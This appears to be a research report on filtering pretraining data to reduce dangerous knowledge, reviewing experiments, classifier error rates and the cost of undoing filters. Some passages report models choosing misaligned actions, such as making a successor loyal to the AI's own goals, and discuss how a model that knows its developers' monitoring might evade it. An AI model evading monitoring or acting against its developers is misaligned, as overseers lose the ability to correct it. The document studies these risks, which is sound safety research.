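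The model seems to have worked out the city during training. An untrained copy essentially failed at the task when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, though they did not let it reason step by step. Models also learned to tell from individual flips whether a coin was biased, and to define a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs.

This is a long way from a model inferring how to make a weapon. The training data contained 5,045 statements about each hidden city and little else, whereas the hints about a dangerous technique might be a few sentences among billions. The researchers call the ability unreliable, and their models never learned some of the functions. They leave open whether models can infer more complicated facts this way.

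But this ability does seem to improve as models become more capable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) taught models facts about fictitious chatbots, then tested whether they could tell which chatbot had produced some sample text. GPT-4o could, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of being able to. Current models are far more capable than any of these. They can also reason in writing when answering a question, which is probably an easier way to combine facts than doing so silently during training.

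Whether a filter can prevent this depends on how many ways there are to infer the dangerous fact. In the dinner-party example, removing any one step would have protected the person. If building a weapon required ten facts, nine of which were in every chemistry textbook, a developer could remove the tenth and leave the textbooks alone. But no single statement about City 50337 was necessary. A filter that removed 95% of the statements would have left about 250, and in principle three accurate distances are enough to locate the city.

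Neither family of categories deals well with information that becomes dangerous only when combined. AILuminate forbids a chatbot to combine available information into a dangerous plan, but version 1.0 tests only single prompts and leaves the cumulative effect of several conversations for later. BioTIER also uses one question at a time. WMDP divides an attack into stages, which could help a developer find the fact that completes a dangerous set. The proposed Biosecurity Data Levels come closest to judging a whole collection, but they cover only certain data on viruses.

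### Common and scarce knowledge

Neither the suitability scale nor Mendu and colleagues' scheme accounts for how easily people can find information elsewhere. AILuminate does, through its rule on uncommon knowledge. Export controls make a similar distinction by exempting published work.

Scarce knowledge is also much easier to filter. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the documents that contain a fact, and a model can learn the fact from one missed copy. The filter has a 95% chance of keeping the fact out of the model if one document contains it, about a 60% chance if ten do (0.95¹⁰), and less than a 1% chance if 100 do. The real figures would differ, because models often learn a fact only after several exposures and a filter's mistakes are not independent. Still, a developer will get more protection from filtering out a rare technique than from trying to filter out something found in thousands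 of textbooks.

Whether knowledge is scarce depends on what people can get from other models as well as from libraries. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, whose weights anyone can download, usually answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 restricted questions. They did not check whether the answers were right, so the count may greatly exaggerate how much dangerous knowledge is freely available. If most of the answers were right, filtering one more model would do less to stop an attacker. But if every developer reasoned this way, none would filter, and the knowledge would become even more widely available.

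### Limited harm and mass harm

The suitability scale gives a score of 5 to both instructions for a small explosive and instructions for a nerve agent. AILuminate does separate indiscriminate weapons from other crimes, but does not rank them.

The rules for government secrets rank information only by the damage its release could do. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if "serious damage", and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies it must be able to identify or describe the damage. These levels are vague, but an official using them would never rate an insult as highly as a weapon design.

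A developer needs a ranking like this to set thresholds for removing documents. For a small explosive, keeping a dangerous document might do nine times as much damage as removing a harmless one, so the developer should remove documents with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. For a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, it might do 999 times as much damage, which lowers the threshold to 0.1%. A document with a 2% chance of being dangerous should therefore be kept if it is about the explosive but removed if it is about the pathogen. Nobody knows the true ratios, but they almost certainly differ enough that putting both subjects in one category would be a mistake.

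BioTIER's sets reflect severity better, though imperfectly. Its middle set includes pathogens designed to affect people with particular genes, which could presumably do harm on a very large scale. The experts may have placed this theme lower because it is further from being possible, in which case the sets combine severity with likelihood.

### Help for novices and help for experts

AILuminate's prompts are written as if from two kinds of user, "naive" and "knowledgeable". The knowledgeable user knows a little about AI safety and might claim to be a safety researcher. Neither label refers to knowledge of chemistry or biology, so the test provides little evidence about whether a chatbot gives more dangerous help to a student or to a professor.

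The suitability scale rates whether a text is suitable for children, which is an unusual way to account for readers' skill when the concern is weapons. BioTIER labels the apparent skill of the person asking. Some developers also distinguish between skill levels when they assess whole models. According to Marshall and colleagues, Anthropic judged in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known kinds of biological weapon. The company judged that the model did not reach its higher threshold, which concerns helping experts and creating new weapons.

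The distinction between these two levels is useful for estimating risk, but it is a poor reason to keep papers that only experts could follow in the training data while removing manuals that would help novices. A language model can explain a difficult paper in simple terms and answer questions about it, so a paper that only 200 people in the world can use may help many more once a model has learned from it.

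### The case for a hybrid

Moderation categories suit some of the other reasons for filtering, most clearly the removal of child sexual abuse material. Under AILuminate, a chatbot may describe violent crimes and weapons but not the sexual abuse of children. This material is harmful in itself, so a developer need not consider what a model could do with it, and a moderator's judgement is as good for a training set as for a social network.

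The case for removing hate speech from training data is weaker. Trained people can recognise it fairly consistently, so the categories work as definitions. But if O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities, removing it will do little to stop a model from being abusive. A developer may still want to remove it for other reasons, such as to avoid giving it more influence.

AILuminate's rule on uncommon knowledge is a more serious reply to the criticism because it shows that people writing categories for chatbots can consider how scarce knowledge is. But in the table, AILuminate's two unclear cases are the pathogen paper and the penetration-testing guide, the most obviously dual-use of the six documents and so the ones where a training filter most needs clear guidance. A filter that followed AILuminate's instruction to treat truly ambiguous material as benign would probably keep both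 in the training data.

The best argument for the moderation categories is that a developer can keep them and add a separate classifier for weapons. OpenAI seems to have done something like this for its gpt-oss models. With two classifiers, a developer doesn't have to use one score to measure both how offensive a text is and how dangerous it is. Each classifier can have its own definitions, experts and threshold.

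The developer should remove a document if either classifier flags it, so that a label such as "Topical" or a score of 0 doesn't keep a dangerous paper in the training data. The weapons classifier should run before any rewriting of the kind Maini and colleagues tried, because a weapons procedure might be harder to detect once it is reworded in gentler language.

Adding a weapons filter to the moderation filter may remove only a little more harmless text. If the moderation filter wrongly removes 3% of harmless text and the weapons filter wrongly removes 2%, together they remove between 3% and 5%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. But the weapons filter's mistakes would mostly be in biology and chemistry, so those subjects could lose much more than the average suggests.

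This is a good defence of keeping moderation categories, but making it means giving up the claim that they can identify dangerous knowledge. In a hybrid, the added classifier would have to identify that knowledge, and outside biology the developer would have to write many of the classifier's definitions. A hybrid would also still judge documents one at a time, so it would not solve the problem of facts that are dangerous only when combined across documents.

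### Text that affects a model's conduct

Some text may matter because it changes how a model tends to behave, whatever the model knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained the first on ordinary data. For the second, they used a word list to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering mentions of other intelligent beings, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The other two had ordinary data plus millions of invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

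The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, the one that went against their developers' wishes.

| Training data | Scenarios that the invented documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
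| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The figures for the covered scenarios were 34% for the model with ordinary data and 9% for the one with added good examples, after both had further training in following instructions and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing between two written options is weak evidence of what a model would do with real power, but the differences are large.

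Neither moderation categories nor weapons-knowledge taxonomies would pick out this text. A safety paper about deceptive AI would probably score 0 on the suitability scale. It would be acceptable under AILuminate, and BioTIER does not cover it. Adding a new category might not be the best solution. The word list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and removing the flagged text helped much less than adding good examples, which made up only about 1% of the data.

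Rathi and Radford treat this as a separate kind of filtering, aimed at misalignment instead of dangerous capabilities. They also mention text about how developers test and monitor AI systems, which belongs partly to both kinds. A model that had learned how its developers test and monitor it might be better at evading them. This knowledge is dangerous in much the same sense as a weapons protocol, except that the model itself, rather than a person, might misuse it. Removing it would have a familiar drawback, because researchers who use models to help design better tests would want those models to understand the old ones.

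## What does each kind of filtering do to a model?

Researchers who filter toxic text mostly measure how a model behaves, such as how often it writes insults, while those who filter technical text mostly measure what it knows. Filtering has had mixed results on behaviour, but it has repeatedly left models much worse at the removed subject, at least until further training.

### Toxic text

Researchers tried to make language models less abusive well before anyone published experiments on filtering out weapons knowledge. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) tested several ways of steering a trained model away from toxic language. Further training on selected text made models less likely to write toxic text unprompted, but a prompt could still lead them to produce it. The researchers doubted that a model could ever fully "forget" the toxic text it had learned from, and recommended examining pretraining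 data more closely.

Removing the toxic text before pretraining avoids that problem but creates another. Rathi and Radford summarise the findings of a 2024 guide to training data by Longpre and colleagues, and of similar later work. Models that saw less toxic text in pretraining wrote less of it, but they were worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests.

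*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) took this idea further by deliberately adding toxic text from the message board 4chan. The table gives one of the study's toxicity scores (lower is better). "Steering" means adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes.

| Pretraining data | Correction afterwards | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 41.4 |
| 10% toxic | none | 49.5 |
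| 10% toxic | prompting | 29.1 |
| 10% toxic | weak steering | 16.3 |

The toxic text made the uncorrected model worse. But when the researchers applied the same corrections to both models, the one trained on toxic text responded better. The benefit shrank when toxic text exceeded 10% of the data. The researchers link that figure to their fairly small models and datasets, so it may not apply to larger ones.

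These results fit those of Maini and colleagues, whose model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues later attacked versions of that team's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful further training. A few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt could also make the models behave badly.

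A developer who filters with moderation categories may therefore not get a better-behaved model, even by a moderator's standards. None of these experiments measured whether the filters also removed dangerous technical knowledge.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues did measure technical knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and compared an unfiltered model with two filtered ones.

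The "strong" filter removed every document that the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final stage richer in specialist text. The "weak" filter did the same in the main part, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless. These were nearly half of the flagged documents, so the weak filter removed only 4.96% of the final stage's documents. Both filtered models were still trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so a shortage of text does not explain the results.

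The team tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. Each question has four answers, so random guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. It therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also made a harder version of the test, with 1,076 questions, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives.

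On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with "circuit breaking", a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

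The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to attack. The team attacked them by training them further on the papers used to define the filter, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted the full attack better than the alternatives in all but one comparison. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. This matters because many companies adapt open models to their own documents and could remove a safeguard by accident.

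Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. The team wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences was harder to attack than a model with either alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both trained it further and supplied the abstract.

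O'Brien and colleagues considered this weakness limited because people who can find the right passage can read it themselves. That view was reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but it is less reassuring for agents that can search for papers and work through them on their own.

### How three percentage points become a third

Anthropic reported a smaller effect from filtering a broader category, text about CBRN weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that removing this text lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they described as a 33% reduction relative to chance.

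The calculation starts from the 25% that a model would score by guessing. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it. The filter therefore removed a third of the advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Measuring from chance is fair, because a model with no relevant knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right, but it can make a small change sound large. If every answer came from either knowledge or a random guess, the unfiltered model would have had the knowledge to answer about 12 questions in 100, and the filtered model about 8. The drop is well outside the stated margins of error, but the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, and the filtered one kept two thirds of it.

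Chen and colleagues saw no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology. They called the model "medium" but did not disclose its size or how much text they removed. They left resistance to further training for later work.

Their most useful finding for anyone defining a category may be that combining two filters failed. They compared six ways of recognising dangerous text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The team then used the small model to flag documents and the large one to check them. Filtering this way did not reduce dangerous knowledge, and the score measuring that knowledge rose slightly.

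The team suspected that its test was misleading because the test documents were written by a language model and looked different from real web pages. It also suggested that the definition of harm was too subtle to convey in brief instructions. A good score on the invented examples did not show that the category would work on real text.

### Removing single tokens

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because models this small contain too little knowledge of weapons to show whether a weapons filter works.

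Their best-known result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model. They measured how well the filtered model predicted medical text, then estimated that an unfiltered model could predict it equally well with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Removing whole documents gave only about a 30-fold slowdown.

Additional computing improves prediction less and less as training continues, so a moderate difference in prediction can correspond to a very large difference in computing. The 7,000-fold figure does not mean that the model's medical answers were 7,000 times worse, or that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing to restore the missing knowledge.

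Tests of medical knowledge are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The researchers also asked the models questions that people commonly search for, and had another model grade the answers. By the researchers' two accounts, filtering tokens made the answers 10 to 20 times less correct. For example, one filtered model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

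Filtering tokens also preserved more biology knowledge than filtering documents when both removed the same amount of medical knowledge. This is encouraging for weapons filters, because vaccine research and pathogen research often appear in the same paper. But medicine has its own vocabulary, used across millions of pages, whereas the dangerous text in a virology paper may use only ordinary virology words. Nobody has shown that a token filter can pick out such text.

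### Larger models and other subjects

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, and other researchers have since found the same with different subjects. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, filtering out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or a programming language. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on other subjects.

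The researchers suggest this happens because a small model improves at virology mostly by learning how English sentences work, which it can do from any text. A large model, they suggest, already knows how sentences work and improves by learning virology, which it can't do if the training data contains none.

This study is closer to real weapons concerns than one on medicine, but the team removed whole academic fields, which it identified largely by where the papers came from. An archive's subject headings are much easier to apply than a judgement about danger. The removed subjects also made up only about 1% of the data, so a filter on the open web would have to find far more scattered material.

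Roland and colleagues also tested filtering with missing labels. For models with 800 million weights, they labelled only half the data and treated the rest as safe. The filtered models still predicted text in the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training, so filtering out half of the relevant text prevented far less than half of the learning.

Their own method did better, matching a model at 60% of its training. It sends what the model learns from labelled text to a separate module, which the developer can later remove. What the model learns from similar unlabelled text seems to end up in the same module, so the method depends less on complete labels. Someone still has to define the subject and label a good share of the text about it.

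Filtering also works on protein models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that removing viral proteins made models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely changed their performance on other tasks. The effect again grew with model size, up to 3 billion weights.

The protein study also compared broad categories with narrow ones. The broadest category covered 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but in models with 650 million weights, filtering it out had only about 1.6 times the effect on skill with viral proteins. A well-chosen narrow category could therefore achieve much of the effect of a broad one, although the broad category's advantage grew with model size. The researchers measured skill with viral proteins in general, so they do not know how much filtering out either category reduces the danger.

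### What it costs to undo a filter

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it on whatever the developer left out. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about a billion weights. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the filtered model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. The table shows the results for their largest model.

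| Safeguard | Medical text needed to undo it (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression during pretraining | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and the model had trained on roughly 20 billion tokens. By this measure, filtering alone gave very little protection against an attacker.

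The replication also weakens Rathi and Radford's claim that token filtering is much harder to undo than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. In their largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token filtering as to undo unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of only about 1.5. The models differed in size and the teams applied both methods somewhat differently, so token filtering's true advantage is uncertain.

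Glarou and Jaggi's method, in the last row, uses the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting a sample of the most medical documents. An attack then took about 20 times as long as it did with filtering alone, and general ability changed little. A badly drawn category does more harm under this method, because the model gets worse at predicting the harmless documents in the sample, whereas filtering only leaves them out.

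These numbers differ greatly from those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose models withstood 305 million tokens. Much of the gap probably comes from the measures, since these numbers track how well a model predicts medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions. A model can get better at predicting articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, which may happen long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. The models O'Brien and colleagues tested were also about seven times as large and had trained on far more text.

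The protein researchers say that training on 305 million tokens, at a cost of less than $100, was enough to restore what filtering had removed in *Deep Ignorance*. But O'Brien and colleagues reported that their models were still resistant at that point, so the figure is better understood as the cost of the longest attack they tried. They agree that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. The protein researchers did measure full recovery in their own models, and it took less than $80 of computing even for the largest.

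The computing required is therefore unlikely to stop a determined attacker, but the difficulty of finding the right text might. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP and its collections of papers were expensive to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. How much harder depends on the category. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so finding them is barely an obstacle, whereas a method known to a few specialists would be much harder to put back into a model.

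Some developers instead try to reduce dangerous abilities after pretraining. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI said in October it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a post-trained successor to Kimi K3. If Moonshot made the reductions only in post-training, what Kimi K3 learned about hacking in pretraining probably remains in the weights. Experiments on other models suggest that further training could quickly restore the ability.

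### Refusing questions about missing knowledge

Filtering could make a model worse at refusing questions about a dangerous subject if it must understand the subject to recognize them. The research on toxic text suggests this, but Rathi and Radford found the opposite with medicine. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

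They attribute the difference from toxicity to the removed material being unfamiliar to the model. A model that has never learned from medical words can refuse whenever they appear. An insult uses words the model has seen in many other contexts, so unfamiliarity doesn't help the model recognise it. But the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse everything in a removed subject, but not to refuse some parts and answer others, as BioTIER's three sets require.

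*Mark, Don't Erase* provides evidence for the other side. Its method keeps hazardous sentences in the training data behind a special marker. After ordinary refusal training, a 14-billion-parameter model refused 97 of 166 virology questions from a general knowledge test, most of which it should have answered. With the paper's method, it refused 33, while its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong.

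They then varied the share of hazardous answers in the training data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, the models that had kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54.

The two findings are compatible. A model may be able to refuse a subject it knows nothing about, or refuse precisely within a subject it knows well, and have the most trouble with subjects it knows only partly. *Mark, Don't Erase* compared its method with refusal training and unlearning but not with filtered pretraining, so it did not test this.

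### Text about badly behaved AI

Tice and colleagues found that adding stories of well-behaved AI helped much more than removing discussion of AI. Doing both helped about as much as adding the stories alone.

Adding examples is also easier, because a developer can do it late in training. The team compared models that saw the stories throughout training with models that saw them only in an extra final stage, about 1% of training. After post-training, the first group made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time and the second group 15.2%. The stories also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

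One result resembles the findings on toxic text. The model that had read extra stories of badly behaved AI made more misaligned choices than the ordinary model before post-training, but fewer afterwards. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to target.

They still see a use for filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, a kind of text Rathi and Radford also mention. Chen and colleagues similarly propose removing research papers that describe effective ways for an AI to deceive or sabotage.

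### The comparison nobody has made

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering whole fields of science or engineering can give durable protection, while filtering aimed at simple behavioral tendencies or narrow scientific topics does not. They also mention a test in which filtering did not work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Because developers seldom reveal how much text they removed, the researchers can't say why the results differ. They leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

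Their conclusion draws on separate experiments. A more direct test would train two matched models, one on data filtered by moderation categories and one on data filtered by a weapons-knowledge taxonomy, and compare their dangerous capabilities. None of the experiments described here made this comparison, and Casper and colleagues cite no such test when they discuss how filtering varies across kinds of harm. The table shows why the existing results cannot replace that comparison.

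| Study | Text removed | Largest model (weights) | Share removed | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | anything unsuitable for a general audience | 1.7 billion | varied | compliance with harmful requests |
| O'Brien and colleagues | biothreat proxy knowledge | 6.9 billion | about 8% of documents | answers to WMDP questions |
| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons | undisclosed | undisclosed | answers to WMDP questions |
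| Rathi and Radford | medicine | 1.8 billion | varied | prediction of medical text; medical exams |
| Roland and colleagues | four technical subjects | 5 billion | about 1% of tokens | prediction of text in each subject |
| Glarou and Jaggi | medicine | 1 billion | 20% of tokens | further training needed to undo the filter |
| Tice and colleagues | discussion of AI | 6.9 billion | about 9% of documents | choice of misaligned actions |

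Maini and colleagues measured willingness, so their results can't be compared with measurements of knowledge. Even the two studies that used WMDP are hard to compare. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it scored about 50% on the biology questions, while Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7% on the questions Anthropic selected. The teams also removed different material.

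A fair test would need at least five models with the same design and the same amount of training. One would train on unfiltered data, one on data filtered by moderation categories, one on data filtered for weapons knowledge and one on data filtered for both. The fifth would train on data with the same amount of text removed at random, to show how much of any effect comes from having less variety. The researchers would then give every model the same tests of dangerous knowledge, neighbouring sciences and refusals, and attack each one with the same further training.

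A well-funded laboratory can afford this. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their 6.9-billion-weight models takes the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on a single specialised chip. At $4 an hour, the price the protein researchers assume, that is $80,000 per model and $400,000 for all five.

A cheaper version of the experiment would need only one new model. O'Brien and colleagues have published their unfiltered and filtered models, and Tice and colleagues have already reused the unfiltered one. Another team could take the same original data, use a moderation filter to remove about 8% of the documents, train a matching model and give it the same tests of dangerous biology knowledge. If moderation categories miss technical papers as often as their definitions suggest, that model should score almost as high as the unfiltered one.

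Even this experiment would test only one moderation filter. Toxicity classifiers disagree so often that a team would have to repeat it with several filters before attributing the result to the categories themselves.

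## How often do classifiers err, and what does an error cost?

A classifier's detection rate is the share of dangerous texts it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. Most published figures come from tests of guard models on short messages. These figures give some idea of how well classifiers recognise weapons content compared with abuse, but filtering training data is harder.

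### Detection by category

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used the BELLS benchmark to test systems that screen users' prompts. When asked simply whether a prompt was harmful, six general-purpose language models, including GPT-4, flagged every CBRN prompt and at least 90% of those about malware and hacking. Specialised products varied much more. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of the CBRN prompts, and two products caught none, although those two are mainly meant to detect attempts to trick a chatbot. The general-purpose models did worst on prompts about expert advice, where the harm is less obvious, catching at most 30%.

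*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to that benchmark, tested 24 systems on 100 prompts for each of 11 harms, plus 300 harmless prompts. By then the best guard models caught about as much as the best general models. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard model from Reflection, the company that built Beam, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests caught in each test.

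| Harm | BELLS-O (average of 24 systems) | Iris |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 90.5% | biological 81.5%; chemical 61.1%; radiological and nuclear 76.6% |
| Cyber offence | 85.9% | 76.3% |
| Sexual content | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Self-harm | 77.6% | 75.3% |
| Privacy | 76.1% | 86.6% |
| Hate speech | 73.3% | 85.0% |

Weapons requests were easier to catch than hate speech in BELLS-O and harder in the Iris test. The choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. For BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, and their sample CBRN prompt asks outright how to create a deadly biological weapon. For the Iris test, Ovalle and colleagues included harmful requests in grey areas, along with harmless requests that look suspicious. Few systems would misjudge a blunt request for a weapon, but a carefully worded chemistry question is harder to classify. Other models had the same trouble,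 and the best of them caught only 65.6% of the requests about chemical weapons.

Iris did better on chatbots' answers, catching 87.6% of those about biological weapons and 91.7% of those about chemical weapons. These results are more relevant to training data, because a document, like an answer, contains the information itself.

The systems behind the BELLS-O averages differ widely. In a single run, a moderation service listed as "analyze-text" caught 90% of the hate speech but only 51% of the CBRN prompts and 7% of the cyber prompts. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a classifier built around moderation categories, but OpenAI's current moderation classifier flagged 88% of the CBRN prompts even though it has no CBRN category, presumably under its broad headings for illicit acts.

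Listing the harm categories did not reliably make general models more accurate. Waibl and colleagues tested four models with both a one-line question about whether a prompt was harmful and longer instructions that listed all 11 harms. Three were more accurate with the one-line question. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, improved from 74.5% to 84.5% accuracy with the longer instructions.

### From short prompts to scientific papers

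The systems tested in BELLS-O wrongly flagged an average of 1.4% of its harmless prompts. Those prompts were everyday requests, so the rate is weak evidence of how often the systems would flag a virology lecture.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model trained on pairs of prompts that use similar vocabulary but differ in intent, to stop it from relying on alarming words. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones, though the paper concludes that most of the apparent misses were labelling errors in the benchmarks. Recognising intent would help little with a paper on altering a pathogen, which could be dangerous even if it was written to help prevent a pandemic.

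Length alone may not be a serious obstacle. Ovalle and colleagues tried Iris on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, and its scores did not get worse. Classifiers that use less compute have to split long documents into pieces. The one that O'Brien and colleagues used scores each piece separately, and the filter removes the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold. If such a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, and its mistakes were independent, the filter would wrongly remove about 18% of harmless books that were 20 pieces long (1 − 0.99²⁰). The classifier could also miss a danger that is apparent only when two pieces are read together.

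Technical content is a bigger problem, because a model that recognises a plain request for a weapon may fail to recognise dangerous technical material. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether general models could screen biological designs, using stand-ins for toxins. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had flagged 75% of the CBRN prompts in BELLS-O, flagged 1% of the stand-ins. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged 78%, but also 18% of the harmless designs. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 38%, but this figure is rough because the rates exclude cases without a verdict, and Opus gave a verdict on only 29 stand-ins.

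Classifiers can also do worse in practice than in tests. Anthropic reported that the real conversations its nuclear weapons classifier screened often fell into grey areas that are hard to reproduce in artificial test data. Chen and colleagues suspected that a similar mismatch caused their two-step CBRN filter to fail.

### Half a billion documents

Dangerous documents are probably a tiny share of the web, so even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can remove far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. Suppose that 50,000 documents in a dataset of 500 million are dangerous and that a classifier catches 90% of them. The table compares two false-positive rates.

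| | 1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous documents removed | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Dangerous documents kept | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless documents removed | about 5 million | about 50,000 |
| Dangerous share of everything removed | 0.9% | 47% |

The classifier with 1% false positives would look excellent in a test where half the documents were dangerous, because about 99% of the documents it flagged would be dangerous (0.9 / 0.91). But in the full dataset, more than 99% of the documents it flags are harmless.

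Only a large test can show that a classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.01%. In BELLS-O, the guard model with the highest detection rate on prompts flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 1.3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would have to run the classifier on about 30,000 harmless documents without a mistake.

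Reducing false positives also reduces the share of harmful material a classifier catches. When Ovalle and colleagues lowered the limit on false positives from 10% to 5%, the share of harmful requests that Iris caught fell from 88.6% to 78.6%. A limit of 0.01% is 500 times as strict as 5%, so the second column of the illustration is probably optimistic. A developer could instead remove a document only when two classifiers flag it. If each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents and caught 90% of dangerous ones, and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly remove only 0.01% of harmless documents but catch only 81% of dangerous ones (0.9²). Real classifiers' mistakes are often not independent, because the same vocabulary causes them.

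The false-positive rate of the *Deep Ignorance* word list depends heavily on which harmless documents a test includes. In one of the paper's test sets, the list found 98% of the documents containing proxy knowledge, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 69% of the others, many of which were ordinary biology papers. On the web it flagged about 8% of all documents, since most pages have nothing to do with biology.

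O'Brien and colleagues also used a language model to label about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged. The model classified only 11% of them as containing proxy knowledge. If those documents were typical, the strong filter, which removed everything the list flagged, wrongly removed about 30 million of the 410 million documents in the main dataset.

### Where to set the threshold

Whether such losses are acceptable depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let L be the cost of losing a harmless document, M the cost of missing a dangerous one, and p the probability that a particular document is dangerous. Removing the document has an expected cost of (1 − p)L, and keeping it has an expected cost of pM. The developer should remove it when keeping it would cost more:

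pM > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + M)

If M equals L, the threshold is 50%. If M is a thousand times L, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the developer should be willing to lose up to 1,000 harmless documents to remove one dangerous one.

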